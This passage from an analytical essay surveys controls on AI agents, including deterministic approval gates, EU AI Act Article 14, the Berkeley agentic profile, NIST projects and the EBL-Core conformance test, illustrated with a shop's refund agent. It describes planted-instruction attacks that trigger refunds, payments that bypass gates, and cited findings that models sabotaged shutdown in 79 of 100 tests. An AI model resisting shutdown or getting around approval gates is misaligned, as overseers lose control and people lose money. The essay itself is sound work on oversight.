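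The probabilities are also hard to obtain. An agent's steps depend on one another, and one language model may serve several layers, so standard statistical methods don't apply directly. Attackers make the probabilities even harder to estimate. In a study the paper cites, leading models missed 12% of requests outside their permitted domain under ordinary conditions and 71% when the requests had been altered adversarially. The value of 0.90 in the robot example is for the case with no attacker.

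### A narrow guarantee with its limits stated

A defender of deterministic gates can accept that a gate doesn't make the whole task safe. Suppose the shop's gate atomically limits unapproved refunds to a total of $1,000 a day. If every payment passes through the gate, the shop can't lose more than that per day to such refunds, whatever the model writes. The shop can rely on this limit without estimating how often the model misreads a message. It can still use probabilistic checks for the choices that the limit leaves open.

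This argument is good for payments, where a refusal usually causes a delay. It is weaker for the care robot, because a strict gate may stop the robot from bringing water that a resident needs. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a layer could certify safety by blocking every action.

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a gate of this kind and states its limits in detail. Faramesh converts each proposal into a standard form, so that two refund requests with the same details in a different order become identical. It then permits, denies or defers the action according to the policy and the current state. The program that performs the action accepts only a signed permission for that exact standard form. Fatmi lists several things that this arrangement cannot provide:

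| Outside the guarantee | What could still happen at the shop |
|---|---|
| A correct policy | The policy permits refunds that the shop meant to forbid |
| An accurate account of the action's meaning and consequences | An approved refund also triggers an unwanted email |
| Safe reasoning by the agent | A planted instruction leads to a refund that the policy permits |
| Protection from malicious staff | A supervisor approves a refund for a friend |
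| Coordination between agents | Two agents each send the customer a replacement kettle |

The gate can't check the agent's reasoning because the standard form doesn't show whether a refund call came from an employee's request or, like the toaster refund, from a planted instruction. The gate lacks information, so the correctness of the agent's intent isn't "undecidable", as Fatmi calls it, in the technical sense that no algorithm could determine it. A gate that also received the source of each value, as CaMeL's interpreter does, could distinguish some of these cases.

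Faramesh also doesn't authorise plans in advance. It can still apply a rule about past actions if the state includes a reliable record of them, so it could block the email containing the customer list.

Fatmi's measurements leave some doubt about the guarantee. The paper reports that none of the listed attempts to bypass the gate succeeded. But it gives a "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by its definition would mean that about seven in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permission. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test program. If those actions ran, the gate did not always block unpermitted actions, even within its stated limits. If they didn't run, the coverage should have been 1.

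## What laws and standards require of agent controls

The online shop wants to prevent unapproved refunds because it loses the money. A regulator or a large customer could also demand that no refund ever goes out without approval, or only that the shop appoint a supervisor, provide a reject button and write the procedure down. Most current laws and standards are closer to the second demand.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

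Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults and stay aware that they may trust its output too readily. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Article requires all these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

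Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly a halt must take effect or what should happen to a tool that is already running. An operator could press the button, see the agent stop and still lose $120 to a refund on another thread, as in Khan's cancellation tests. The Article doesn't define "safe state" either, though a lawyer might argue that this outcome isn't one.

The word "reverse" also fits a recommendation better than a payment. A manager can overrule a system that recommends rejecting a job applicant. But when an agent's output is a request to a payment provider, nobody can reverse it after the commit point, and the shop can only try to get the money back.

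Article 14 allows providers to build oversight into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out, or do both. A provider could therefore supply an approval step that holds back only the effects placed after it, and instruct developers in a manual to place every effect there. This control relies on developers following a convention, which Article 14 seems to allow as long as the resulting oversight is effective.

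One paragraph is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The measures must ensure that the deployer doesn't act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is a safety property in Schneider's sense, because acting on an unconfirmed match breaks the rule immediately. There are exceptions for policing, migration and border control. The law doesn't prescribe a gate, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two confirmations automatically.

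The same recital comes closest to requiring a structural guarantee. It calls for oversight measures that guarantee, where appropriate, "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". This is essentially the requirement of Anderson's panel that a monitor be tamper-proof. But a recital only helps courts interpret the articles and creates no duty of its own, and Article 14 doesn't include this constraint.

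### Which agents must comply, and from when

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside assessment (Annex I). Or its intended purpose can be on a list of sensitive uses (Annex III). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, describes that list as exhaustive.

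The shop's refund agent isn't on the list. The nearest entries concern public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls. Even under the credit entry, the draft guidelines exclude systems that only provide customer service, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The agent that mishandled a commercial property policy in Bhadane and colleagues' example probably isn't on the list either, since the insurance entry covers only life and health.

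By contrast, the European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes systems like the welfare agent that Hossain and colleagues corrupted as high-risk, because they decide who is eligible for essential public benefits. Under the draft guidelines, the provider couldn't avoid this classification just by adding a human approver. Dividing the work among several agents wouldn't help either, because the Commission would assess linked agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A provider can claim an exemption for a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but approving and denying claims goes well beyond such a task.

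Article 14 doesn't yet apply even to the welfare agent. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The regulation cites two reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and some countries had not set up their supervisory authorities in time.

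A provider that has put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling more units of the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. How long an agent stays exempt may depend largely on whether a new language model counts as a significant change, an issue the recital on this grace period doesn't mention.

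The missing standards affect the substance of the law as well as its timetable. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. Such a standard could turn "effectively overseen" into a testable rule, such as one that no payment may reach its commit point while a decision is pending. The amending regulation mentions agentic AI only in a list of codes for the kinds of system an assessment body is competent to assess, and the code adds no requirement for the agents themselves.

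The shop already has some duties under the Act. It must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, although the amended text doesn't require it to guarantee any particular level. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, reports that transparency obligations apply from 2 August 2026 and are meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with an AI system. The customer with the broken kettle should therefore be able to tell that an AI is answering, but neither duty affects when the refund goes out.

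### Checkpoints and approval gates

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile in February 2026. The profile is voluntary and extends the AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nada Madkour and Jessica Newman led the six-person team that wrote it. The team argues that existing approaches concentrate on the model and so don't adequately address systems that make their own decisions and pursue sub-goals, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

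The profile recommends treating agents as untrusted, giving them as few permissions as possible, and requiring a human to check their work at certain points. For example, a check may be required after an agent has run unsupervised for a set time or made a set number of calls to outside software, or when a request falls outside its agreed scope.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a critique from March 2026, calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agent risks but finds its controls inadequate. Its main objection is that checkpoints come too late, because an agent has already made the decisions that matter by the time it reaches a threshold. The critique would instead require human authorisation before any sensitive action.

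A checkpoint can stop an action in advance or only review it afterward, depending on where the developer puts it. If the shop checks its agent after every 50 calls, the refund for the kettle may be call number three, and the check will come too late to stop it. But if the software counts payment calls and refuses the sixth until a human has reviewed the first five, it enforces the rule "no more than five payments without a review" whatever the model writes. This checkpoint would interrupt the run of ten $499 refunds that AWS's example policy allows. The software can also hold a request outside the agent's scope until a human answers.

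Each tool call an agent makes is a separate message that ordinary software has to carry out, so a checkpoint can fit there. This makes the critic's further argument, that agents don't work in discrete steps, unconvincing. That argument would also undermine the critic's own remedy, since an approval gate needs discrete actions to approve.

The objections about shutdown are stronger. The profile recommends automatic shutdown when an agent exceeds a threshold, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards to stop agents from circumventing either. It cites evidence that models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 tests. The critic points out that the profile doesn't explain how shutdown would still work against an agent that tries to circumvent it, and that stopping one agent doesn't stop others it has already given tasks and access keys. An organization that could revoke those keys,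 or had never let the agents hold them, would be much better protected than one that could only shut agents down.

The critic takes these alternatives from their own catalogue of 48 controls. They include a filter that allows only listed actions, limits on spending, and a rollback control that "reverts changes". These are sensible headings, but the critique doesn't specify how to enforce them. A rollback control couldn't unsend an email, for instance. Someone would also have to write the filter's list in advance, which is close to the fixed permission boundary that the critic rejects.

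### NIST's work on agents

NIST's most direct work on agent identity and permissions is a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example solutions from commercially available technology, published it in February. The law firm Pillsbury describes the project as a search for practical ways to authenticate agents, define their permissions and enforce those permissions in companies. The comment period closed on 2 April. The work may lead to a demonstration of how existing identity standards apply to agents that use databases and other software.

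This would help answer one of the shop's questions about authority, namely which agent is asking and what it may do. It wouldn't control the order of events, so an agent could prove its identity, hold a valid permission to issue refunds, and still pay before the supervisor has answered.

A second project would adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed sets of adapted controls, called overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. The name dates from October 2026, after an executive order required federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST has published a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but the project page has no draft of either agent overlay.

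None of this binds the shop. Pillsbury notes, though, that NIST's voluntary frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers put in contracts. Two US security agencies, CISA and the NSA, have also issued guidance on adopting agents. The guidance, dated 30 April, sorts the risks into five categories, according to Openlayer's *Agentic AI Risk* (2026).

### A conformance test for the moment of release

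A more exact proposal came from a Chinese security company in September 2026. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines EBL-Core, a set of requirements for the "execution boundary", the last point at which software can deny an action before it has an outside effect. Wu, Zhang and Wang observe that two well-designed systems may disagree about what an approval covers, what evidence it needed or when it stops being valid. EBL-Core is meant to answer these questions in one way that an outsider can test.

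At the boundary, a decision function takes everything that may affect the answer:

Γ<sub>K</sub>(*P*, *I*, *x*, *Ev*, *Ctx*, *t*) → (*d*, *r*, π)

For the shop, *x* is the finished refund request, with its order number and amount, and *I* is a trusted record of what the employee asked for. *K* is the root policy, which might require a supervisor's approval for every refund. *P* is an operational policy. It may add conditions, such as proof that the kettle came back, but can't weaken the root policy. *Ev* is the evidence, *Ctx* is the relevant circumstances, and *t* is the time. The function returns a decision *d*, a reason *r* and a derivation π that a separate program can check.

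A conforming system has to show, among other things, that:

- the decision covers the exact action, and not an earlier plan or a request in plain language;
- every required piece of evidence is valid, so that missing, expired, conflicting or unknown evidence blocks the action;
- a relevant change to the action, the policy or the evidence leads to a refusal or a new decision;
- permission to act is a separate grant, which works once and which the operator can revoke until then.

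The evidence that counts is a set of test cases with specified results. Wu and colleagues supply a small program for financial transfers that gave the specified result in 34 fixed cases and in 15 checks that altered inputs or followed a grant through its life cycle. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts competed to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, an attempt to revoke a grant competed with an attempt to use it, and every trial ended in a permitted state. These race tests are a strength, and LangGraph's conformance suite has no comparable tests.

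Passing the tests is still weak evidence about a finished product. The grants in the test program exist only in memory, and nobody has yet shown that independently written systems would agree. Wu and colleagues also state that conformance doesn't establish complete mediation, the truth of the evidence or the correct execution of the action.

### A rejection that arrives after the payment

Suppose the shop's agent pays the $120 refund from a parallel branch without any approval, and the supervisor clicks "reject" half a second later.

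| Text | Status in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Law, but not yet applicable | Doesn't cover the shop. A high-risk agent would probably breach it once it applies |
| EU transparency duties | Law, applicable since August | Satisfied if the customer could tell that an AI was answering |
| Berkeley profile | Voluntary | Satisfied on paper if the shop had set checkpoints and a shutdown procedure |
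| The Stanford critic's approval gate | Voluntary proposal | Breached, because the payment came before authorisation |
| NIST concept paper | Draft | Contains no rule for the shop to breach |
| NIST agent overlays | Planned | No text yet |
| EBL-Core | Research proposal | Breached if the gate released the payment, but not if the payment bypassed the gate |

The Article 14 entry is the most debatable. If the welfare agent pays a claim while an official is still reading it, and the official then rejects the claim, the provider could point to the reject button, the working stop button and a manual that explains both. It could also argue that the authority can ask for the money back, and that the law requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". But Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, and an official can't override the agent's decision with a reject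 button that has no effect on the payment. The better reading seems to be that this is a breach, though no court can have tested it because the requirement doesn't apply yet.

EBL-Core is clearer, but only about the gate. If the root policy requires approval, the missing approval should block the grant, so a gate that released this refund fails the standard. In the LangGraph example, however, the refund tool never calls a gate, so the shop could have a conforming gate and still lose the money because of how it connected the tool.

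If the supervisor had approved the refund at three o'clock and changed their mind five minutes later, after the payment had left, the payment would satisfy even the critic's approval gate, because it had a valid approval at the time. To distinguish that case from the kettle refund, an auditor needs a reliable record of when each decision arrived and when the payment left. For the kettle, the record would show that the payment left without approval and that the rejection arrived half a second later. Tallam designs the five-plane architecture's records so that auditors and regulators can detect tampering and reconstruct a decision even from partial evidence. The design follows an old security principle that a system which can't prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably.
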